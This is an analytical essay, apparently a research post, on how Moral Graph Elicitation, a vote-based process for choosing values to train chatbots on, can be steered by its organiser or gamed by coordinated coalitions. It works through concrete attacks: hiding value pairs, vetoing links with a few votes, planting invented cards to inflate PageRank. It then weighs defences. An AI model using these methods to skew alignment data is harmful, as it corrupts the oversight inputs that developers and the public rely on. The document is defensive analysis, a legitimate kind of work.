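When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate claims, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. That safeguard would do little for MGE, because a story about an invented astronomy enthusiast can't be factually wrong. The newer model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, but a request to write in praise of discipline would give a model no reason to refuse.

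The interview may also affect the votes that follow it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. MGE participants read the AI-written stories soon after such a conversation, so they may be more receptive to a story about personal fulfilment.

These studies do give one reason to prefer participants' own stories, which would probably be less persuasive than AI-written ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat human persuaders, including elite debaters, in discussions of British policy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models shifted views on immigration about one and a half times as much as a short video of a human advocate.

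### What else does the organiser choose?

An organiser could steer the result through the wording of the scenario, without interfering with the stories. The parent in the trial's scenario asks how to make the boy "behave properly". If the parent had asked how to help a son who loves computers, fewer participants would have thought of discipline.

The contexts matter just as much. Participants judged curiosity wiser "when motivation is an issue", but they might have preferred discipline "when an exam is tomorrow". A model writes the contexts, and participants see them only when they vote. Contexts also matter after the vote, when a chatbot uses the graph. In Klingefjord and colleagues' demonstration, a model described each point in the conversation as a context and looked for similar contexts in the graph. Whoever runs that step influences which winning value applies to which user.

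The organiser also controls which pairs of values people get to compare. If the 85 cards were spread evenly over the three scenarios, there would be about 1,160 possible pairs within scenarios, too many for 1,500 votes to cover properly. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post, participants see a possible improvement on their own value only if the team's prompts and embedding models, which measure similarity of meaning, have found a good candidate. The final graph links fewer than one in ten of the possible pairs.

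For a pair that does appear, the organiser could have the model write a dozen stories and keep the one that a test audience accepts most often. Hackenburg and colleagues automated something similar by training a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, but that of the leading commercial models by much less.

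The organiser then sets the thresholds at which votes become a link, which the next section covers. The designers leave a link out when participants' disagreement can't be resolved, which they say happens about 4% of the time. The model then uses its own discretion, which in practice means whatever behaviour the company has already trained into it.

The choice of ranking method can also change which value wins, even when the votes are the same. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was Informed Autonomy. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues counted direct votes instead. They present this as a success for PageRank, because it brought out a value common among people with relevant experience.

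The design post also describes a setting, h, for how far up the chain of wiser values to look for a winner. The institute writes that this would ideally lead to a model "wiser than what most users would expect, or would vote for themselves". That may be a good aim, but it lets whoever sets h depart from what participants chose.

### What would an audit catch?

The institute answers such worries with the readable graph and the audit trail. These are an advantage over training on thousands of paid workers' comparisons, where nobody can easily tell which value each choice expressed. But even a complete audit trail would leave gaps.

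| Organiser's choice | What an auditor with full records could see | What leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and contexts | The wording that participants saw | Other wordings that the organiser tried in private |
| Stories | Every story that people voted on | Discarded drafts, and reversed stories that nobody wrote |
| Pairs of values | Which pairs people voted on | Whether the organiser left out a pair on purpose |
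| Thresholds and ranking | The votes, and how other settings would change the winners | Whether the organiser chose the settings after seeing the votes |

The most serious weakness is that some pairs of cards are never put to a vote. Suppose a company that sells educational games runs the process and wants Igniting Curiosity to win, and the only card that most people would judge wiser is one about finishing what you start. The company only has to avoid showing people that pair. An auditor could see that nobody voted on it, but nobody voted on most other pairs either.

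*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) calls a similar problem in online deliberation "silent narrowing". When there are more arguments than anyone can read, something has to choose which ones each voter sees, and no single selection looks censored.

Reading the graph would not help much here either. Readers would notice a card telling ChatGPT to recommend a sponsor's products, but the company in this example is choosing between two respectable values, so anyone who looked up the winner would find a sensible card and a pleasant story.

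The organiser could also test several versions of the prompts in private, then use the most favourable one in public. At $3 per interview, testing ten versions on 100 people each would cost $3,000. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the public run, because its audit trail would be complete and accurate.

Most of the remedies involve settling choices before the process starts. The organiser could publish the scenarios, prompts, thresholds and ranking settings in advance, which would rule out changing them after the vote. To prevent rehearsed answers, an outside body could write several versions of the prompts and pick one at random on the day.

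Syed and colleagues argue that arguments should be selected by a published rule that any participant can recompute from public records. In their simulations with artificial voters, such a rule's coverage of the range of reasons in play fell only 3.5 percentage points short of the best any method could achieve. MGE already does part of this, because it chooses the three stories closest to each participant's own card. But a language model decides which cards to group together, and its answer may change from one run to the next, so an auditor couldn't reliably reproduce it.

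A lottery would be easier to check. If one of each participant's three stories came from a set of 25 pairs drawn at random, each pair would get 20 votes from 500 participants. If participants often saw a gain in wisdom between values that the model had never paired, the organiser would know that the graph was missing important links. In the simulations, when every submission gave proper reasons, random selection covered them about as well as the published rule, but it fell behind when some submissions gave none.

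Syed and colleagues also warn that a published rule isn't enough if the operator controls the database, because they can quietly remove entries. They propose that participants keep their own copies of the records. MGE could more simply give each participant a receipt with the stories they read and the answers they gave. Participants could then prove it if the published data left out their vote or altered a story they had read.

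## How many coordinated votes does it take to change one link?

Receipts would let participants prove that the organiser counted their votes, but they wouldn't stop a group from agreeing beforehand how to answer. Such a group could remove a link without manipulating the interviewer or the stories, as long as enough of its members were shown the right story. In a graph the size of the 2023 trial's, seven coordinated votes would remove a typical link, and as few as two or three might be enough, depending on settings that the designers describe only in words.

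### The rules for a link

Klingefjord and colleagues' system creates a link between two values if a majority of participants agree that one is wiser than the other in a particular context. In practice, only participants who saw the story about that pair count toward the majority.

The Meaning Alignment Institute describes stricter rules in its account of the trial. Voters had four possible answers: wiser, less wise, a parallel concern and unsure. The team threw out a link if "a substantial minority" thought it should point the other way. It also threw out links where the answers were too scattered across the four options, which it measured by their entropy:

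H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of voters who gave answer i. H is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when the four answers are equally common. The team made no link that would close a loop and considered a pair only if enough people had voted on it. The team says it looks for three things before making a link but lists only two, so the published description may leave out a rule.

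Neither account specifies how large a substantial minority is, how much entropy is too much or how many votes are enough. The institute refers readers to the project's code for the details, and the code of all the grant projects is public, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. These numbers determine how many hostile votes an attack needs, so they belong next to the rules, where participants can see them. Attackers would see them there too, but they can already look them up in the code.

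### Fifteen votes per link

The trial could collect an average of at most 15 votes for each of the 100 links in the final graph. The average was probably lower, because some votes must have gone to pairs that never became links. The institute's 2023 account mentions only 71 candidate links with enough votes, but the paper reports 100 links a few months later. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The team may have counted a pair once for each context, or lowered the number of votes it required.

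The votes were probably uneven as well, because some cards belonged to many more people than others. About 13 of the 60 participants with personal experience of the abortion question ended up with the Informed Autonomy card, so a coalition of a dozen people with the same card would not have stood out.

Fifteen votes is also a small sample of honest opinion. If 60% of the people who might see a story would call the move wiser, a random 15 of them would still fail to produce a majority about one time in five. On a close pair, two or three coordinated votes would look like random variation.

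### A worked example

Suppose 15 people vote on the move from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity. Eleven say the person became wiser, two say less wise and two are unsure. Since 73% voted "wiser", the graph includes the link to Igniting Curiosity.

If seven coalition members now vote "less wise", curiosity has 11 of 22 votes, exactly half, and loses its majority. If 12 do, "less wise" has 14 of 27 votes, a majority for discipline. This would create a link in the opposite direction only if the software counts a "less wise" vote on one story as support for the reversed link. The paper mentions only three answers (yes, no and not sure), and a "no" might mean only that the two values are about different things.

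In general, if w people say wiser, r say less wise and n vote in total, a coalition needs

2w − n votes to end the majority, and n − 2r + 1 votes to create the opposite one.

A unanimous link with 15 votes would survive 14 hostile votes, but a single hostile vote would remove a link that eight out of 15 voters supported.

Seven people are 1.4% of 500, and 12 are 2.4%. At $3 an interview, hiring seven participants would cost $21, if they could get past the organiser's checks. A political movement might not need to hire anyone. If one American adult in 25 belongs to it, even a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 members, which is more than enough to change one link.

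The example also assumes that the coalition adds its votes to the honest ones. If the organiser stops at 500 participants, each coalition member takes an honest participant's place. Five hostile votes among 15 would then be enough on average, because the ten honest voters would cast only about seven votes for curiosity.

### What the veto changes

The rule about a substantial minority makes links easier to remove and harder to reverse. Ending the majority takes seven hostile votes, but fewer might already count as a substantial minority. Reversing the link is harder because the 11 people who preferred curiosity then become a minority that can veto the new link. The figures below start from the same 15 votes.

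| Share of opposing votes that deletes a link | Coalition votes to remove the link | Coalition votes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No veto, majority only | 7 | 12 |
| One third | 5 | 19 |
| One quarter | 3 | 30 |
| One fifth | 2 | 41 |

A low threshold helps keep false links out, but it also lets any three like-minded people delete true ones. A higher threshold makes deletion harder but reversal easier, and with 15 votes per link, no threshold makes both hard.

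The designers' caution is reasonable when disagreement is sincere, since a missing link does less harm than a wrong one. But a coalition often gains from a missing link. People who want ChatGPT to recommend discipline only need to remove the link that marks curiosity as wiser, without persuading anyone that discipline is the wiser of the two.

The entropy rule gives them a less noticeable method. Suppose six members vote on the original link, and four say that the person moved to a parallel concern, one says less wise and one is unsure. The tally is now 11 wiser, three less wise, four parallel and three unsure. Curiosity still has a majority, and only three of the 21 voters chose less wise. But the entropy has risen from 1.10 to 1.75, close to the maximum of 2, and the system may well drop the link because the votes are too scattered. An auditor looking at these votes would probably conclude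 that GPT-4 had written a confusing story.

### Getting in front of the right story

All of this assumes that coalition members see the story they want to vote on. The software shows each participant the three stories closest to their own card, so that people vote on matters relevant to their concerns. If it assigned stories at random, most coalition members would see other stories.

It also lets participants choose what they vote on. Members of a group that wants to remove the link from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity can pick the parenting scenario and paraphrase the published Inspiring Discipline card to the interviewer, so that the system merges their drafts with that card.

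Merging helps the attacker here, because seven members with the same card are all at the same distance from every story. Unless the pool of stories changes between their visits, all seven see the same three stories, so the group can remove up to three links instead of one. The 20 movement members in a random sample could form two groups of seven, each with its own card, and remove six links. If a quarter of the votes were enough for a veto, they could form six groups of three and remove 18 links, almost a fifth of the trial's graph.

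Members who really care about discipline wouldn't have to lie, and some wouldn't even have to coordinate. A few dozen parents who follow the same parenting author would get similar cards, see the same stories and vote the same way, and the graph would record their view as general agreement about that pair.

A coalition can also create a new link by writing a card. Suppose it wants discipline to beat curiosity. A member describes a new value, such as "Practice That Sets Curiosity Free", centered on the moment when steady effort lets a child do what they were curious about. The card appears to balance the two existing values, which fits the story-writing prompts' criteria for a wiser value. If the model pairs the card with Igniting Curiosity and writes a story, the other members will be among the first to see it because their cards are close by.

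This link starts with no votes, so there are no honest votes to outweigh. If a candidate link needs at least five votes, five members can create it on their own, with unanimous support. They would do best to act late. Klingefjord and colleagues write that the system generates stories continuously in the background, so a card that arrives on the last day gets few honest voters.

The coalition depends on the model, which may not pair the cards the coalition wants or may propose the link in the opposite direction. The interviewer may also write a card that doesn't match the coalition's target. Members who failed would lose 15 minutes each and could tell the others which phrases had worked.

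### Do loops expose a coalition?

The designers hoped that groups trying to win would reveal themselves by creating the cycles mentioned earlier. Their design post explains that this would happen because group A's answers will point one way and group B's the other.

This probably won't happen when only two groups disagree. Suppose 60 traditional parents rank discipline above family harmony and family harmony above curiosity, and 40 others rank them in reverse. If all 100 vote on every pair, the traditional parents win each vote by 60 to 40, and the graph gets three consistent links with discipline at the top. Any two groups with consistent rankings give the same result, since the larger group wins every pair on which they disagree. Their conflict appears as a 40% minority on each link, which the veto should catch if the organiser sets its threshold low enough.

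When everyone votes on every pair, a loop requires at least three different rankings. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and three groups of sincere voters can produce it. Loops can also arise in MGE because different people vote on different pairs, so each link reflects the views of its own small group of voters. A loop therefore means that the votes don't form one consistent ranking, which can happen with or without a conspiracy.

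A single organised group that meets no opposition creates loops in the graph only if it wants to, so the games company from the earlier examples would produce a graph with fewer loops than honest voters do.

A group that only wants to block links can exploit the way loops are handled. When the trial produced its one small loop, the team ignored all the links in it. Suppose honest voters have created a link from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity and another from Igniting Curiosity to a card called Patient Listening, each with 11 votes out of 15. Supporters of discipline who want to remove both links would need seven votes for each. But if they can create a link from Patient Listening back to Inspiring Discipline, the three links form a loop, and under the trial's rule all three would be ignored. If nobody else had voted on that third pair and the minimum was five votes, five people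 could cancel two links that had 22 votes between them.

The designers have described the rule for loops in different ways, and the difference matters to an attacker. According to the institute's account of the trial, the team made no link where it would create a loop, which could mean refusing only the last link to arrive. A coalition would then want to vote early, so that the system refuses the honest link. The design post goes further and suggests that the links should be "aggressively unwound" and the related votes erased, which would discard honest votes along with the coalition's.

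Attackers can also benefit from what happens after a deletion. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that where loops show a real conflict of interests, the organiser could train separate personalised models or settle the matter another way, such as by voting. A large faction that is losing in the moral graph but would win a vote therefore has a good reason to force a loop.

A better rule would remove only the weakest link in a loop. Ranked pairs, an existing voting method, does something similar by accepting the strongest majorities first and skipping any result that would complete a loop. The organiser should measure strength by the number of votes, not the percentage. The coalition's new link with five votes out of five would then be removed instead of an honest link with 11 out of 15, even though its percentage is higher.

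### What 2 out of 71 can tell us

The institute dropped two of its 71 candidate links (under 3%) because people disagreed about the direction. The team presents this as a sign that people agree about wisdom more than we tend to think.

The low figure for contested links is encouraging about the trial itself. It suggests that there was no fight between two heavily opposed camps voting on the same stories, which would have produced many more contested links. It is also evidence against a large campaign to block links, since blocking them by open opposition would have raised the number too.

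The percentage of links with contention can't rule out that a group created some of the links. If five members agreed on a pair that nobody else had seen, the pair would count as a link without any contention and lower the percentage. The percentage also leaves out links that failed because the answers were scattered, and a careful group would block a link by scattering its answers.

The 71 pairs weren't a random selection either, because the model proposed each move and wrote a story in its favour. Even for honest voters under the same conditions, two out of 71 is a small number to generalise from. If the trial were repeated, one link in 12 could easily be contested even if nothing had changed.

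A planned attack would make the figure more useful. In a process with 500 participants, the organiser could secretly recruit 20 people, tell them which links to remove, and see whether the share of contested links rises enough for someone unaware of the exercise to notice. At $3 per interview, the extra cost would be $60.

### Defences and what they cost

Random assignment of stories does the most to protect a single link. The table below gives the average number of coalition members needed to cast 7 or 12 votes on one chosen link, assuming the 100 links are spread evenly over the three scenarios.

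| How the software assigns stories | Members for 7 votes | Members for 12 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the participant's own card | 7 | 12 |
| At random within a scenario the participant picks | 78 | 134 |
| At random, with the scenario also assigned | 234 | 400 |

The middle row shows that a coalition could target its votes by sending everybody to the same scenario.

Random assignment doesn't stop a large coalition, because the votes that miss one link land on others. If 78 members all picked the parenting scenario, they would cast about seven votes on each of its 33 links. But they would then make up nearly a third of the people in that scenario. Random assignment therefore keeps a small group from having a large effect on one link, which is roughly the protection an ordinary vote gives.

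The drawback is that people would judge values they may know little about. A parent whose card concerns homework might have nothing to say about two cards on family meals, and the designers want wisdom to come from people with relevant experience. Voters without that experience may also rely more on the story, which GPT-4 wrote to persuade. A mixture like the earlier lottery might work better, with two stories chosen by similarity and one at random. If voters matched to a link by similarity disagree with those matched at random, the organiser can look into it, though the disagreement may only reflect a difference in experience.

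More votes per link would help against small groups. With 60 votes in the same proportions as in the example (44 wiser, eight less wise and eight unsure), a coalition would need 28 votes instead of seven to end the majority. The organiser would need about 2,000 participants for the trial's 100 links, costing $6,000 at $3 each. But 28 is still 1.4% of 2,000. A larger process would therefore make it harder to hire enough voters on a fixed budget, but it would help less against a movement with a fixed share of the population, because the movement's votes would grow in proportion.

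Asking each participant to read more stories would add votes without recruiting more people, but each coalition member would get extra votes too.

In 2023 the institute wanted to expand from three scenarios to 100, with participants from around the world, and estimated that participants and model use would cost $50,000. If the number of links grew in proportion, the graph would have about 3,300. Keeping 15 votes on each link would take nearly 17,000 people, and paying them $3 each would by itself use up the $50,000. The larger graph would cover far more of what people ask ChatGPT, but each link would be as easy to change as it was in the trial.

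The organiser could also search the records for groups of people who voted identically, which takes little effort and would catch a clumsy attack. In the example, about 13% of honest voters said "less wise". The chance that seven particular honest voters would all say so independently is below one in a million, so seven such votes from accounts that arrived in the same hour would be worth investigating.

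Coordinated voting is hard to detect because each participant casts only three votes. With four possible answers per vote, there are only 64 possible records, and most honest people choose "wiser" most of the time. Participants with the same card also see the same stories. Identical records would therefore be common among people who have never met, which would make it hard to spot a coalition that votes in favour of links. A coalition that votes against links can spread its visits over several weeks to be less noticeable.

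Even a correct match doesn't show that anybody cheated. Seven members of one congregation might have similar cards and vote the same way because they share a faith. Deleting their votes as a suspected attack would silence the kind of minority whose experience the designers hope will rise through the graph. Giving less weight to similar votes would be gentler, but the votes of people in close communities would still count for less than other people's.

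The last option is to require a majority within each political group as well as overall. The institute considered the bridging formulas that Polis and Community Notes use, which reward support from people who usually disagree. It decided it didn't need them because its links already showed agreement between Republicans and Democrats. It checked this by searching its data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and both thought a third was wiser. But the link rule doesn't depend on who the voters are, so all 11 supporters in the example could belong to one party.

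With separate majorities, a coalition from one side could no longer create a link alone. But it could more easily block one, because it would only have to win among seven or eight voters from its own side. Members could also claim to belong to the other party when they sign up, because the organiser relies on what they report.

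## How easily can a coalition push a value up the ranking?

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to pick the winning values for each context, and a developer would train a model on those winners. A coalition therefore gains little from creating a link unless the link changes which value wins. In a graph as sparse as the trial's, one well-placed link could move a value from last place to first.

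### How PageRank scores a value

PageRank gives every card in the graph a score, which in its simplest form is

score = 1 + 0.85 × the sum, over incoming links, of (the source's score ÷ the source's number of outgoing links)

Each card starts with one point. It then passes 85% of its score to the cards it links to, divided equally among them, so points flow from less wise values to wiser ones. The formula comes from web search, where it measures how often someone would land on a page if they clicked a random link most of the time, usually with a probability of 0.85, and otherwise jumped to a random page.

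Suppose participants judged card C wiser than A and B, and card D wiser than C. A fifth card, X, has no links. Nothing links to A, B or X, so each scores 1. C scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.70, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.70 = 3.30.

D comes first with one incoming link, ahead of C with two, because C passes on to D the support it got from A and B. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first vote counts as indirect support for D, though neither participant has compared D with B. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming moral judgements carry over in this way, and say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

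### Two ways to reach first place

A coalition that wants X to win could create a link from D to X. It could also invent three cards and link each of them to X. The table gives the scores in each case.

| Card | Honest graph | Link from D to X | Three invented cards linked to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 each | 1.00 each | 1.00 each |
| C | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| D | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
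| X | 1.00 | 3.80 | 3.55 |

The link from D gives X the support of everyone who preferred C to A, including people who might think X is a terrible value. The three invented cards let X win without any connection to the honest part of the graph.

If a new link needs five votes, as assumed earlier, five coalition members are enough to add the link from D, provided honest participants whose cards resemble D don't vote against it.

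The invented cards would meet less opposition, because few honest participants would have cards close to them. First, four members could describe X and the three invented values to the interviewer. Five more members with similar cards could then cast three votes each, enough for all three links. This plan would take nine people and cost $27 at $3 an interview. Both plans depend on the model pairing the cards as the coalition wants, and the second also fails if the system merges the invented cards into existing ones.

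A larger coalition can push X much higher. In a 500-person process, a coalition of 25 (5%) could have ten members plant X and nine invented cards. The other 15 would have 45 votes, enough for nine links, and X would then score 8.65.

If the leading card has score S and its only outgoing link goes to X, then X gets 1 + 0.85 × S, which is higher than S only when S is below about 6.67. An honest card with seven incoming links, each from a card with no incoming links of its own, would score 6.95 and stay ahead of X. But the trial's graph had 100 links for 85 values, or just over one per card, so few cards probably had that much support.

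Splitting the graph by context could make an attack even easier. If the ranking for "when motivation is an issue" uses only the links that hold in that context, the coalition might be competing against three or four links from honest participants instead of 100.

### Why Informed Autonomy rose

The trial's best evidence for PageRank is that it put Informed Autonomy at the top, while a count of direct votes did not. Informed Autonomy was the most common value among participants with experience of the abortion question.

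As the worked example shows, a value that only a few people hold can beat a popular one if participants judge it wiser, because it then receives most of the popular value's score. If X stands for what a dozen experienced women described, the link from D to X is the system working as intended, but X would also score 3.80 if a coalition had planted it.

It's also hard to tell from the trial how reliably PageRank moves experts' values up the ranking. The paper's abstract says the process "often results" in expert values rising to the top, but the case study follows only one value, Informed Autonomy, in detail. Of the participants with relevant experience, 78% expressed one of 19 other values. If those values stayed low while Informed Autonomy rose, it may have risen because many kinds of people liked it, rather than because experts held it.

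The team could rerun the ranking on its existing data after removing the votes of everyone who holds the Informed Autonomy card. If the value stayed on top, people who don't hold it would have put it there, as the designers hope. A value that a coalition had pushed up by voting for its own cards would probably fall. The test would miss a coalition whose members hold several different cards, but it would take very little effort.

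Another remedy is to make a link's strength depend on how many people support it. Suppose a link needs ten supporters to pass on its full amount, and passes on half with five. A link from D planted by five people would then give X 2.40 instead of 3.80, leaving it behind both C and D. But a value that five experienced people recognised as wiser would also score 2.40, so the rule would hold back small groups of experts as well as small coalitions.

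### What theorems show about fake identities

Computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone proposed a moral graph. In online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, people vouch for one another, and a cheat can create extra accounts to vouch for the original one. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman examined which scoring rules can withstand this, and they studied PageRank the following year. According to Traupman, the main negative result is that any system is vulnerable in theory if its scores stay the same when the nodes are relabelled.

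Ordinary PageRank has this symmetry, because a card's score depends only on the pattern of links around it. An attacker who can add cards and links freely can therefore reproduce any pattern. In the worked example, the attacker could copy A, B and C and put X in D's place, which would give X the same score as D, 3.30. Linking one more invented card to X would raise its score to 4.15.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of a similar result. The proof places an exact copy of any graph next to the original, with no links between them. One of the two must receive at least half of the total score. If a spammer owns that half, the spammer gets its score without paying for anything. The proof applies to every rule that doesn't favor certain nodes because someone trusts them.

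Their model also puts a price on cheating. A spammer can create new pages for free but must pay to take over existing ones, and can't take over trusted pages at all. A ranking method is spam resistant to degree σ if the organiser can set prices so that

share of the total price paid ÷ share of the total score gained ≥ σ

With σ = 0.5, for example, a spammer who wants a fifth of the total score must pay at least a tenth of what it would cost to buy every untrusted page. Ordinary PageRank has zero spam resistance because new pages are free and each one receives some score.

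The impossibility result covers only symmetric systems. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric systems are proof against fake identities. Such a system has to treat some participants or cards differently from the rest.

### The best attack looks uncoordinated

In the early 2000s, web campaigners exploited PageRank's weakness with attacks known as Google bombs. One made the US president's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". Some needed as few as 25 links.

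Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2018), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, found that attackers do best by linking only to the target and not to each other, even though a link from an important page counts for more. The table applies their formulas to the three invented cards from the worked example.

| How the three invented cards link | Score of X |
|---|---|
| Only to X | 3.55 |
| All to X, and two of them also to the third | 3.42 |
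| All to X, and also to each other in a ring | 3.22 |
| All to X, and each to both of the others | 2.96 |

D scores 3.30, so X wins only with the first two arrangements. Each extra link diverts points that would otherwise go directly to X. Adalı and colleagues prove that the direct arrangement is also best in any larger graph, for both the target's score and its rank.

This makes a coalition hard to spot in the moral graph. The most effective set of invented cards has no links between the cards, so it looks like several people reaching the same insight from different starting points, as the designers hope people will. The arrangements that would look suspicious work less well, and they contain loops, which the trial's rules discard anyway.

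A coalition can hide even better if it gives up some of its gain. Suppose supporters of D link their three invented cards to C instead of D. D's score rises from 3.30 to 5.46, compared with 5.85 if they had linked the cards directly to D. The increase is 15% smaller, but an auditor who checks the links to D sees only the honest one from C.

### What changes when the nodes are values

A web page's owner chooses where it links, but in MGE the model has to propose each pair of cards and participants have to vote for the link. So Farach-Colton and colleagues' assumption that new nodes and links are free doesn't hold. An attacker needs an interview for each invented card and votes for each link, which gives MGE some spam resistance even with ordinary PageRank. The amount of resistance depends on how easily the attacker can recruit participants.

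The same rule helps against link farms, which work on the web, where someone builds a group of pages to support one page. Each participant can submit only one card and cast only three votes, so a coalition needs many members or many fake accounts to build a large farm of invented cards.

But participants arrive one after another, which gives attackers time to react. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied rankings built from pairwise comparisons under this condition. Their attacker can't change votes already cast and doesn't know which votes will follow, but can add fabricated comparisons during collection. The attacker could choose which item came first under two established ranking methods, HodgeRank and Rank Centrality. This setting resembles a process that stays open for weeks while its organiser publishes the graph as it grows, although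 neither method is PageRank and MGE's vote thresholds would block some fabricated comparisons.

### Near-copies of a value

A candidate can lose an election because a similar candidate splits their vote. Voting theorists call a method independent of clones if adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change whether that candidate or one of its copies wins. Ranked pairs, the voting method suggested earlier for handling loops, has this property. PageRank lacks it, which a coalition could exploit in two ways.

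Suppose a coalition that prefers C to D submits D2, a value that differs from D in only one line. Participants sincerely judge both D and D2 to be wiser than C. C now divides its support between them, so D and D2 each score 2.15, and C comes first with 2.70. The votes for D2 would therefore lead the model to learn C, even though participants consider both D and D2 wiser.

Supporters of X could instead submit near-copies of a value that almost everyone considers poor, such as three versions of a card about making children comply without explanation. Honest participants who read the stories would say that someone who moved from any of these to X had become wiser. Each link adds 0.85 to X's score, so three links raise it to 3.55 and put X in first place. All the votes are sincere, so a search for coordinated voting would find nothing. The trick depends on the model pairing the weak cards with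 X. If it also pairs them with D, and participants agree that D is wiser too, both cards gain equally and D stays ahead.

Merging duplicate cards is the main defence, but a strict test for duplicates lets through a copy with one real difference. The organiser could leave the test strict and keep similar cards separate, but score them as a family. C would then pass its support to D and D2 as one family, which would score 3.30 and win. The three cards about compliance would count as one source, leaving X with 1.85. Someone still has to decide how similar two cards must be to count as family. That rule could change the winner, so the organiser should publish it before the first interview.

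### Starting from trusted values

Web engineers deal with invented pages by giving starting points only to pages they trust. If A and B are the trusted cards in the worked example, they start with one point each and the other cards start with none. The invented cards have nothing to pass on, so X scores 0.

But the honest ranking changes too. C now scores 0.85 × 2 = 1.70 and D scores 0.85 × 1.70 = 1.45, so C wins although participants judged D to be wiser. Each step away from the trusted cards lowers the score by 15%, so a value whose support comes through a single card can never overtake that card. This loss of accuracy is tolerable on the web, but in the moral graph the wisest values are meant to be at the end of the chain, so it works against the purpose of the ranking.

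Farach-Colton and colleagues call this kind of error "distortion". To reduce it, they propose running the ranking once from each of several trusted pages and keeping each page's lowest score. With k trusted pages, the combined ranking resists spam almost as well as a ranking from one trusted page, within a factor of roughly 3k. If the trusted pages are chosen well, it also has much less distortion.

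This wouldn't fix the worked example. Starting from A alone or from B alone gives C 0.85 and D 0.72, so ranking by lowest score still puts C first. The proof of low distortion applies to graphs where a random reader can quickly get from any page to any other. In the moral graph, links lead towards wiser values and the designers remove loops, so a reader who has reached D can never return to A.

Choosing the trusted cards is also a political decision. A search engineer can trust a university's website without endorsing everything on it, but an organiser who chose two trusted values would be deciding which moral starting points count. Any value that participants hadn't connected to those two would score 0, including an honest one from a group the organiser had overlooked.

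A milder version would give each card as many starting points as it has holders. Suppose 20 people hold each of A, B, C and D. C then scores 54.0 and D 65.9, so the honest order doesn't change. The nine coalition members from the earlier plan would add at most nine starting points in total, too few for their invented cards to matter. But a link from D would lift a value with one holder to 57.0 and into second place.

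This rule protects the ranking from invented cards without requiring anyone to choose the right values in advance. It also makes PageRank more like a vote count. Informed Autonomy might still have won, since at least 13 people held that card, but a value that only one hospice nurse described would be much less likely to rise.

### Simulated coalitions in argument graphs

Two sets of simulations from 2026 show what larger coalitions can do to a related system, the deliberative poll, in which people read a selection of arguments, ranked by software, before they vote. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) simulated such a poll with 1,000 artificial voters. They asked whether to respond to the AI revolution with a basic income, and whether to respond with guaranteed housing, food and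 emergency healthcare.

The voters took turns. Each saw the 20 top-ranked arguments on each side and then voted. About half cited an argument from the list, a tenth wrote their own, and the rest voted without giving one. Voters who had an argument could link it to one it supported and one it rebutted. An argument ranked higher if voters cited it or if it linked to popular arguments.

The researchers assigned each argument one or more reasons from a list of 30 per side. They measured coverage, the share of the reasons raised so far that appeared in the arguments a voter saw. With no coalition, coverage averaged 0.81. They then gave a coalition of 5% to 25% of the voters one of two strategies and ran each case 200 times.

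In the first strategy, coalition members wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most popular argument on their side. Coverage didn't change significantly at any coalition size. In the second strategy, every member wrote an argument with the same two reasons and linked it to the most popular arguments on both sides. This flooding pushed other reasons off the list. The table gives coverage for the question about housing, food and healthcare.

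| Coalition's share of voters | Every link counts equally | Links count by how many people made them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Syed and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the flooding attack in a larger study of about 17,000 runs. Their detailed results for a 25% coalition are lower, at 0.23 when every link counts equally and 0.38 when links are weighted by how many people made them, but their summary gives 0.34 and 0.44. In both studies, weighting links this way preserved more of the reasons.

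Another test separated the effect of repetition from the effect of volume. A coalition of the same size that wrote and linked just as much, but gave varied reasons, reduced coverage only from 0.82 to 0.75. About four fifths of the original loss therefore came from members repeating the same content.

In the next test, coalition members could work together by signing the same links, which makes each link count for more. This backfired on the coalition. With a 25% coalition and links weighted by the number of people, coverage rose from 0.37 when members acted alone to 0.61 in groups of ten and 0.76 in groups of 50. Members who sign someone else's argument don't add one of their own, so the coalition fills fewer places on the list.

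Some of this is encouraging for MGE. Its rule that several people must support a link forces a coalition to commit members in the same way. Alssadi and colleagues suggest merging or refusing arguments that add no new reasons, and MGE already merges cards. A coalition would have to flood the graph with near-copies that the model accepts as different. Participants with similar cards might then use their three votes on stories about the coalition's values.

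The finding that linking to popular arguments does no harm is less reassuring, because the researchers measured the range of reasons voters saw. They say the strategy did distort the ranking, as intended. A poll can tolerate one argument moving up a list of 20, but distortion matters more in the moral graph, where the top card guides the model's behavior. The attack would also work differently there. A card gains from the cards that link to it, so a coalition can't help X by linking it to D and would instead need enough votes for a link from D to X.

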